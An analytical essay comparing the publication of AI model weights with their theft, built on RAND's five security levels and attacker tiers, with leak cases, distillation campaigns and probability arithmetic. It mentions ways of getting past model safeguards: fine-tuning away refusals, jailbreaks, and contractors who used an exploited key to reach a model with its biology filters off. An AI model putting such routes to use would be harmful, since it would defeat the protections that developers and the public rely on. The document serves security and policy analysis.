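# Publishing AI model weights compared with losing them to every class of attacker

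## What do weight-security levels measure?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. They determine how the model responds to any input, so anyone who has the weights has, for most purposes, the model. Some developers keep the weights secret and only let people use the model, while others publish them for anyone to download. Weight security is about how hard it is to copy secret weights from a developer's systems without permission, and who could do it. RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, graded that difficulty on a five-step scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). People now also use the scale in debates about publishing weights, to compare publishing a model with having it stolen.

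### Closed models, open weights and theft

Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated in 2024 that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A thief with the weights skips the data collection, the research and the months of computing. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief can perhaps infer from the weights.

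The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or rented servers. Users send inputs and receive outputs through a website or an API, an interface that lets other software use the model. An open-weight release makes the weights themselves public. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places gated access, researcher-only access and staged release between these two options. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and watches what happens at each step.

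A developer that hosts its model has several ways to limit misuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, detecting odd activity, revoking access, updating the safeguards, investigating abuse, and withdrawing the model. These work because every request passes through the developer's machines, where filters can check both questions and answers. Bans work because users can only reach the model through an account. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's computer, so the developer can't see or block its requests.

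Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are copied with the file, but a determined user can soon remove them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, explained in a 2024 report that people can do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. This takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. They can then share the altered model.

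A developer cannot take back weights it has published. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them. As NTIA pointed out, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator who could be asked to remove the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this irreversibility among the distinctive risks of open weights, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it makes every precaution before release more important.

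The contrast with closed models is only partial. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning through the developer's own API. A very large model usually needs a commercial data centre to run, which, as NTIA noted, makes takedown requests more effective than they are against a small model that fits on a laptop. Some control therefore remains after publication, but it passes to the companies that distribute models and rent out hardware.

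Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads published weights, because the file is the same and the developer sees equally little of what happens to it. Weights had already leaked at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice. RAND cited press reports of leaked models from Meta and Mistral that had ranked among the best of their day.

### The five tiers of attacker

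RAND's researchers sorted attempted thefts by "operational capacity" (OC). Each tier is a combination of people, time, money and prior advantages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions in full.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
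| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access |
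| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and physical-entry teams | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

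The figures are rough ceilings, because each tier includes operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described. The titles are only illustrations, and RAND tells readers to follow the definition where a title and its definition conflict. The budget grows unevenly, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND treats the tiers as points on a continuum, so there is no reason to expect real attackers to cluster at them.

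OC4 and OC5 operations also differ in frequency. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.

### What each security level requires

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker tiers, OC1 to OC5, so a system at SL3 should stop OC3 operations, a system at SL4 should stop OC4 operations, and so on. The claims are weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures that a system at that level would probably need.

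SL1 is ordinary corporate security. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, and the company records who opens sensitive files. RAND judged that SL1 reliably protects against only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the developer applies standard security practices thoroughly. It stores the weights only on servers, not laptops, and has outsiders test its defences. The SL2 threat model excludes employees who steal the weights, although RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

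At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker already has something it shouldn't, such as a staff member's login or a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Authorised staff therefore work with the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. The developer also runs a programme to detect insider threats and puts two independent layers of security between an intruder and the weights.

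At SL4, the developer builds limits into hardware at critical points instead of trusting software. One limit caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This helps because a model's answers are small, while the weights of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) run to terabytes. At one megabyte per second, one terabyte takes more than eleven days to get out, which gives the developer time to notice. The SL4 benchmark also calls for four independent layers of security and for confidential computing, in which specialised hardware protects the weights even while the model is running.

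SL5 calls for eight layers of security and for keeping the weights on an isolated network, except where the model has to serve users. RAND's 2024 report described this level as "currently not possible". Its lead author, Sella Nevo, later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a priority operation by a top state. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo asks the US government to fund the missing pieces.

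*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft written for a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its design isolates the whole development network and then isolates the weights again inside it, in "weight enclaves" that each sit in one building and have a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth. Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted drives, carried by hand or by vehicle. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The facilities in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which would only run finished models, would have similar constraints, with limited connectivity and fixed software.

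### How to read the scale

Each attacker tier has, by definition, all the capacities of the tiers below it, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below. A system that can't stop an OC1 operation therefore can't be expected to stop one from any higher tier. RAND acknowledges that a single ranking is a simplification, because it combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, and an actual attacker may have a lot of one but little of another.

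A level also describes the whole system, because an attacker needs only one open route to the weights, and securing one route doesn't close the others. Excellent network security doesn't stop a bribed engineer from taking the weights, or protect a forgotten second copy on a badly secured server.

The tiers rank operations by the effort behind a single attempt, not by who makes it or what they want the model for. RAND puts experienced hackers in OC1 when they attack with no particular target, and capable hacker groups in OC2 when the job is a low priority for them. An intelligence service that gives one officer a few days, $1,000 and no access to its infrastructure is running an OC1 operation. A state can work at any tier, while an amateur is normally confined to the lowest.

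OC3 includes two kinds of attacker who have little in common. A crime syndicate has skill, money and tools but starts outside the building, while a disgruntled senior researcher starts inside and may have no hacking skill. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The tier also includes well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. A claim that a model is safe from OC3 therefore covers several kinds of attacker, and a company could easily be protected against one but not another.

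### Where the scores come from, and where experts disagreed

RAND based the scale on expert judgement, supported by examples of real attacks where it could find them. The researchers interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others came from government, the security industry and independent AI research, and two were specialists in insider threats.

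RAND listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and asked how feasible each would be for each tier of attacker. A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance of success, each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. RAND also discarded any opinion that conflicted with documented cases.

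In the resulting table, 28 of the 38 methods score 1 for OC1. Only three reach 3: attacking software that the victim hasn't updated, tricking employees, and using passwords or keys that have already leaked. For OC5, 20 methods score 5. Bribery scores 1 for the two lowest tiers and 4 for OC3. The benchmarks roughly follow these scores. A defence against a method first appears at the lowest security level whose matching tier scores above 1 for that method. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

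A score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds against an imagined average technology company with SL1 defences, plus whatever specific barrier the method has to beat. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain, so the score is not the chance of stealing a model. Many attempts together have a better chance of success than one. In the OC3 column, each score belongs to whichever member of the tier is best at that method, the gang for one and the employee for another, so no single OC3 attacker is as capable across all the methods as the column suggests.

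The experts mostly agreed on what OC1 to OC3 operations can do and on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3 and, above that, about fundamentals. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, others that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern two years later, with agreement on basic security practices and sharp dispute over costly measures. Experts from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Claims about what an amateur can steal are therefore better supported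 than claims about what a state can steal.

The scores describe feasibility in 2024 and may be going out of date. RAND expected the nature of several methods to change very quickly, including social engineering, password cracking and all attacks specific to AI systems. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. The definitions would still apply, because they compare an operation with the work of a certain number of skilled people, whether or not those people exist. One person whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals over several months is running something close to an OC3 operation, whatever it cost. But if lone amateurs can do this, they no longer belong at the bottom of the scale, and a defence built to SL1 or SL2 stops fewer lone attackers than it did when RAND wrote the benchmarks.

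## Is publishing weights the same as failing against the weakest attacker?

If SL1 means keeping amateurs out, a published model doesn't reach even SL1, and everyone more capable than the amateurs gets it too. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system at SL1, the lowest level, can likely stop OC1 operations, the weakest tier.
2. Each tier has all the capacities of the tiers below it, so a system that can't stop OC1 can't stop any other tier.
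3. Publishing weights stops nobody from getting them, so it doesn't stop OC1.
4. Publication therefore leaves every tier, from OC1 to OC5, able to get the model.

The conclusion follows from step 3 alone, because a file that anyone can download is as available to spies as it is to hobbyists. Steps 1 and 2 are needed only for the comparison with theft, where a company whose servers an amateur can break into has also left them open to crime syndicates and states. Step 2 is more doubtful than step 1 because RAND's single ranking is a simplification. An error in the ranking would weaken the claim about badly guarded weights but not the claim about published weights.

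Step 4 covers getting the model but not running it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning such models requires hardware and expertise.

Publishing weights gives away far more than failing against the weakest attacker does. RAND gives amateurs low scores on most of its methods of attack, so a developer slightly short of SL1, the lowest security level RAND defines, would still keep many of them out. Publication lets all of them have the weights. It therefore ranks below SL1, and "SL0" would be a natural name for it, although RAND doesn't use that term.

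The numbered argument is a reconstruction, mostly from RAND's definitions. No author seems to have published it in this form, though several come close. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter post, summarises the SL1 to SL5 scale and describes most of the leading Chinese models as "completely open weight and unprotected". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep the most advanced weights away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They use one phrase, "unsecured or open-weight AI", for something that increases the danger, but they don't use RAND's tiers.

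Google DeepMind's policies also come close to this view. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* argued for protecting weights from theft because their "release" could let people remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) used "access" instead when announcing an updated framework. With either word, the danger comes from people having the weights, however they got them. Other specialists treat publication and theft separately. *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, covers only closed models and calls open weights "a whole other situation".

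### What RAND says about public models

RAND also distinguishes publishing weights from failing to secure them. Its 2024 report excludes models whose weights are not "critical to secure", and it gives danger to public safety as one reason why weights might be critical. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. It says the decision to publish a future model should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

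On this view, the release decision comes first, when a developer decides whether it needs to keep anyone away from the model. If so, it can use the security levels to choose how much protection it needs. Otherwise the scale has nothing to measure, and it would be odd to give the published model a bad score. But RAND's position doesn't contradict step 4, because guarding a copy of a public model is pointless when everyone can already get another one.

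RAND's wording also lets outsiders check whether a developer is consistent. A developer that considers a model too dangerous for criminals to steal has accepted that the risks justify controlling access. If it then publishes the same model, it should explain why. New evidence may have changed its estimate of the risk, or it may think the benefits are large enough. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for the second reason. It lets Google accept lower security for a model with dangerous capabilities if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

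Developers also guard weights for commercial reasons. VentureBeat's late-2023 article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that Meta had committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to staff whose jobs required it, and had also published the weights of Llama 2. A company can want to keep a model from its competitors until launch day without thinking that the model is dangerous.

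### How theft differs from publication

An attempted theft can fail. Nevo gives an example in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 percent confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the file is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 percent. Similarly, if 20 unconnected hackers each have a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent, but only those who succeed have the model.

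*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies in a mathematical model. While the developer restricts access, each group has some chance, below one, of obtaining an adequate substitute by a given date, for example by stealing the weights, building a similar model independently, or using a competitor's release. Publication raises that chance to one for every group at once, though the increase is much larger for some groups than for others.

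Theft also costs something, although the cost varies more than the budgets in RAND's table suggest. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. States can reuse tools and access they already have, so one more operation costs them much less than developing the capability did. But Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, says AI companies would probably tighten their security after a theft, which might leave the attacker with only one chance, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many. Downloading published weights costs very little and doesn't make the next download any harder.

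RAND's feasibility scores reflect experts' estimates of whether an attacker would go ahead, given the costs and risks, as well as whether the attack would work. Publication removes most of the reasons for holding back. Someone who would never break into a company, for fear of prison or lack of interest, can legally download the weights in an afternoon. Commey models some of these people as "opportunistic adversaries", whose numbers grow as access gets cheaper. The attacker tiers exclude them because the tiers rank operations, and these people would never have launched one. "Every tier" therefore leaves out what may be the largest group of new users, most of whom presumably mean no harm.

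But a theft can stay secret, and in that respect it can be worse than publication. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations downloaded. They chose more than 200 of those organisations to exploit. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer could lose its weights to a state and carry on for years as if they were secret. After publication, governments and security teams know that the model is out and can test their own systems with it, though they don't know who has downloaded it.

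A state that steals a model to get ahead of its rivals has good reason not to share it, but other thieves do share. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's original Llama model online. Nevo doesn't regard this as a major security event, because Meta was giving the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to publish them anyway. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, also reportedly leaked shortly before Meta published it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses this case to argue that developers of closed models should plan for leaks, and that precautions designed for open models would probably help them too. Once a thief posts the weights publicly, everyone has the same access as after an open release, so publication is close to equivalent to a public leak but very different from theft by a spy who keeps the file.

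Finally, a developer that publishes can choose what to publish and when. It could train the model without virology data, for example, as *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recommends for models that might otherwise help amateurs make bioweapons. A thief takes whatever is on the server, which may include versions the developer never meant to release.

### Neither can be undone

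A developer can't recall either stolen or published weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that malicious users can easily ignore restrictions in a licence, so legal terms don't help much. Publication can't be contained, but there is perhaps some hope of containing a theft if investigators discover it before the thief has shared the file, because they are then looking for one copy.

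When Rodriguez and Harris raised the possibility that the problem shrinks as newer models make the old one obsolete, Nevo answered that it depends on what the attacker wants. In a contest between countries, a stolen model loses value as better models appear, although it might still give the thief years of advantage. Someone who wants to do "something terrible" gains nothing from the newest model if the old one is good enough. Only better defences, such as a vaccine or a software fix, would make the old model less dangerous.

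Mistakes are also more serious when publication can't be undone. A company has to find any dangerous ability before it publishes, and testing isn't good enough to guarantee that. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Many publishers don't run the tests that exist. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes for open weights, and most met none.

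Commey treats irreversibility as a separate loss. In the main version of Commey's model, policies that publish weights carry a one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies, while hosted models carry none. Zero is too low for hosted models because, as Commey accepts, a break-in at the developer could also cause a lasting loss. Commey varies the figure in other runs. A hosted model should probably carry the same loss as a published one, multiplied by the chance that someone steals the weights and spreads them. This would be a small fraction of the loss from publishing if the weights are well guarded, but could be most of it if they are not.

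### Can a gift be a security failure?

One could object that a developer that publishes its weights hasn't failed at defending them, because it isn't trying to keep anyone out. Some supporters of open models would go further. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that security usually comes from being open, because anyone can look for problems. That is a different sense of "security" from the one in RAND's levels, which measure only what Nevo calls the confidentiality of the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that confidentiality on purpose, even if openness helps people find and fix flaws.

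The objection is right about the word "failing", but the argument doesn't need that word. Step 4 is about who can get the model, which doesn't depend on whether the developer was careless or generous. The distinction does matter when judging the developer. A company that loses its weights to an amateur has failed at something it was trying to do, while publishing them is a choice that could be good, depending on how much harm and benefit follow.

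A person can take weight theft very seriously and still accept the publication of models that can't do much damage. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat in 2023 that protecting Claude's weights took up almost half his time, and that his main worry was dangerous technology spreading, not the loss of intellectual property. He also agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks that concerned the company.

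The question is harder for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It still argues that releasing them would probably do more good than harm, because it expects open models to reduce the even larger risk of an AI takeover. Many readers will reject that trade-off, and the post does not go as far as recommending such releases. But opponents of release disagree with the post about how large the benefits are, not about who would get the model.

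Commey reaches a similar result with equations, comparing four policies that range from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions. Each policy is best under some assumptions about harm, benefit and how fast attackers find substitutes. To conclude from step 4 that a developer shouldn't publish, one must also assume that the people who gain access would do more harm with the model than the release does good.

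## Who gets a model that they could not have stolen?

Publication gives nothing new to an attacker who would have stolen the weights anyway. An attacker's gain depends on p, the chance that it would have obtained the weights without publication, counting all its attempts in a fixed period such as the year after the developer finishes the model. Publication raises that chance to 1, so it adds 1 − p. An intelligence service that was 95 percent likely to steal the weights gains 5 percentage points, while an amateur with a 1 percent chance gains 99.

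### Better security makes publication a larger change

The table compares a developer at SL2, which has thorough but standard security, with one at SL4, which has several independent layers of security and limits built into hardware. The percentages are illustrative, since RAND gives none. They follow the rule that a developer at a given level should usually stop attackers in the matching tier and below.

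| Attacker | Chance of theft at SL2 | Added by publication | Chance of theft at SL4 | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1% | 99 points | 0% | 100 points |
| OC2 | 10% | 90 points | 1% | 99 points |
| OC3 | 60% | 40 points | 5% | 95 points |
| OC4 | 95% | 5 points | 20% | 80 points |
| OC5 | 99% | 1 point | 80% | 20 points |

At SL2, OC1 and OC2 get about 80 percent of the total gain from publication. At SL4, OC3 and OC4 also make large gains. With one attacker from each of the five tiers, an average of 2.65 would steal the SL2 developer's model, and 1.06 would steal the SL4 developer's. Publication gives all five the model, so it adds an average of 2.35 attackers at SL2 and 3.94 at SL4.

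Publication leaves both developers in the same situation, but the better-protected one gives up more protection. Almost all of the difference comes from the upper three attacker tiers. The OC1 row hardly changes, because an amateur was very unlikely to steal either model. For someone who worries mainly about amateurs, publication therefore makes about the same difference whether the developer is at SL2 or SL4.

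A developer with poor security could use this arithmetic to argue that foreign spies probably have its model already, so publishing it would add little. That may be true of the spies, but accepting the argument would reward the developer for neglecting its security. It would be fairer to compare publication with the security that the developer could reasonably have had. Even on the SL2 figures, the developer could not make this argument about the two lowest tiers of attacker.

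Counting one attacker per tier is also misleading, because far more people could run an OC1 operation than an OC5 operation. If N attackers in a tier want the model and each has a probability p of stealing it, publication gives it to an average of N × (1 − p) attackers who would not otherwise have had it. That number could be very large for the lowest tiers, but it doesn't measure how much harm those attackers would do.

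### Repeated attempts add up

RAND's feasibility scores are for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a chance s of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is 2 percent, a group that tries once a month has about a 33 percent chance of succeeding within 20 months, and about an 87 percent chance within 100 months.

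Eleven such attempts would give the table's 20 percent for OC4 against SL4. RAND thinks a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so 11 isn't many, although those operations are spread over all the state's targets.

Real attempts are not independent. If the same defence stops all 20, the overall chance of success stays close to 2 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance than the formula predicts, at least until the developer notices and responds.

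The number of attackers matters in the same way. If 1,000 amateurs each try once, the developer has to keep each one's chance of success below about 1 in 9,500 to keep the chance of any theft below 10 percent. At the table's 1 percent, at least one theft would be practically certain. Whether the others benefit depends on what a successful thief does with the file.

### One leak can supply every tier

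A thief who posts the weights online gives them to everyone. Let q be the chance that an attacker steals the weights personally, and L the chance that someone else steals and posts them. The attacker fails to get the weights only if neither happens. If the two events are independent, the attacker's chance of getting the weights is therefore p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − L).

Suppose only OC3 thieves would share the file, and they do so one time in six. For the SL2 developer, L, the chance that the file is stolen and shared, is then 10 percent. This raises an amateur's chance of getting the model from 1 percent to about 11 percent, so publication adds 89 percentage points instead of 99. For the SL4 developer, L is below 1 percent, and the amateur's chance barely rises. An amateur's access to a closed model may therefore depend more on whether more skilled thieves share it than on the amateur's own skill.

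The best-known leaks are weak evidence about skilled thieves. RAND cites two, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model that press coverage described as close to GPT-4 in performance, whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with outside researchers who applied for access, so a leak didn't require anyone to hack Meta. When many outsiders hold a copy, L depends on all of them, and strong security at the developer does little to lower it. A staged release avoids this weakness if partners use the model through the developer's servers instead of receiving the weights.

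Thieves can also share stolen weights with a few chosen recipients. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and passing them to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The charge concerned trade secrets in general, but an insider could pass on weights in the same way, which would raise each recipient's chance of getting the model without launching an attack.

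In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, a US hosting company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed in October 2026 that someone had misused its internal credentials. Its investigation later found that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, specifies that these included incomplete model weights and that Fireworks had at first detected no access to customers' models. On October 24, attackers reached the company's development machines by a different route, through an outside cloud provider.

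Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the group behind the first breach as well known and financially motivated. That resembles the crime syndicates in OC3, but RAND's tiers depend on the resources behind an operation, which nobody has published. The stolen models may also be worth little, because incomplete weights may not work and some of the models Fireworks hosts are already public. Notion, a software company affected by the breaches, used Fireworks to run open-weight models. But a developer that keeps private weights with a host relies on the security of the host and its suppliers.

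### A secret theft gives a state something that publication does not

A state that steals a model and keeps quiet may gain an advantage over rivals that lack it, whereas publication gives those rivals the model too.

Suppose two rival states try to steal the model from the SL4 developer in the table. The stronger state, using an OC5 operation, has an 80 percent chance of success, and the weaker one, using OC4 operations, has a 20 percent chance. If the thefts are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that only the stronger state gets the model and a 4 percent chance that only the weaker one does. If the developer publishes the weights, both states are certain to get it. Publication therefore raises the stronger state's chance of getting the model by 20 percentage points but removes its 64 percent chance of having the model when its rival does not. The stronger state might well prefer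 that the developer keep the weights secret.

The weaker state's chance of having the model rises by 80 percentage points, and it no longer has to fear that only its rival has it. Publication therefore most helps states that are good at using AI but not at stealing it. For the strongest states, 1 − p overstates the benefit, although downloading the model saves them the expense of an operation and the embarrassment of being caught.

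### Other ways to get a closed model's abilities

The comparison so far has been between publication and theft of the weights. But an attacker may only want the model's capabilities, and there are ways to get those without stealing the weights.

The simplest alternative to having the weights is to use the developer's service like any other customer. For work the developer allows, such as ordinary programming, a paying user already has nearly everything the weights would provide. For work it forbids, the user has to get past refusals, filters and account bans. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, says the leading US companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse. The companies are improving, but they also want their products to be easy to use, and each extra check makes that harder.

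To include such substitutes in the calculation, let r be the chance that an attacker who fails to get the weights gets a substitute, and let f be the substitute's value for the attacker's purpose as a fraction of the full model's. Publication then adds (1 − p)(1 − rf). For an amateur who has a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights and wants help with permitted coding, r and f are both close to 1, so publication adds almost nothing. If the same amateur wants help with something the filters nearly always stop, r is still close to 1 but f might be 0.1, and publication adds about 89 points. The gain therefore depends on the task as well as the attacker, and it is largest for the tasks that the safeguards block most reliably.

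Some people use models through other customers' accounts. Criminals take over an organisation's access and resell it, which security researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant call "LLMjacking". Greig reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the selling to others. A buyer therefore needs money but little skill, though the access lasts only until someone notices the bill or the developer blocks the account.

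Limiting a model to selected users doesn't always keep others out either. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes reports that outsiders had reached the model by guessing where it was hosted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers what may be the same incident. It reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic cut off their access the day it found out, and nobody took any weights. It could not have cut off access this way if they had taken the weights or if it had published them.

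### Training a copy on a model's outputs

Companies with enough computing power can also use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model without permission transfers some of its abilities but not its weights. RAND includes distillation in its 38 methods of attack. Most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of all the AI-specific methods was very uncertain, both then and in the future.

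By 2026, US companies and officials were describing distillation as routine. According to Just Security, as early as 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Fox News reported that in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of large-scale distillation in a memo to a congressional committee, and Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models. Fox News also reported Anthropic's allegation that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fake accounts. A White House memo in April described tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

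On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. MeriTalk reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and said they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

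These accusations come from competitors and a rival government. The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied them and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. But several US developers and agencies have described the same practice, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong that it happens. Its importance is harder to judge, because the numbers of accounts and tokens measure how much the companies copied but not how much their models improved as a result.

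Anthropic has provided some direct evidence by training base models on transcripts from its own service and measuring how much they improved. It also tested two defences, one that shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original and one that paraphrases some of the text the model writes between steps of a task. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, the defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them. Without the defences, then, copying transferred useful ability, including in areas that Anthropic considers high-risk.

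Distillation makes the most difference for well-funded organisations. A company that could run an OC3 operation against the SL4 developer might have a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights. If it also has a 90 percent chance of making a copy that is 70 percent as useful, publication adds about 35 points instead of 95. These figures are invented too, but they illustrate how a developer with excellent protection of its weights may have a much smaller lead over its rivals than the theft figures suggest. Amateurs usually can't afford to train such a copy, so they benefit only if the company that made it publishes it.

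The routes also affect one another. Developers are verifying customers more carefully and making distillation harder. Anthropic's report predicts that this will make theft more attractive, because every other way to use the model without safeguards becomes harder. A developer that closes the other routes may therefore need stronger weight security just to keep p the same.

### Which attackers can a leading developer stop?

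Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as rud.is summarises it, says that the company's protections are designed to protect against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those insiders and states.

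In RAND's terms, this covers OC1, OC2 and much of OC3. It falls short of a claim to SL3, because OC3 includes insiders as well as crime syndicates. If the description is accurate, publishing Anthropic's weights would help OC1 and OC2 attackers and criminal gangs a lot, and would probably help leading states less. It could still help those states, because a company that doesn't promise protection against a state can still defeat many of its attempts.

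The report lists ten protective measures, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. That is sensible if the caveats would help a thief, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the measures work.

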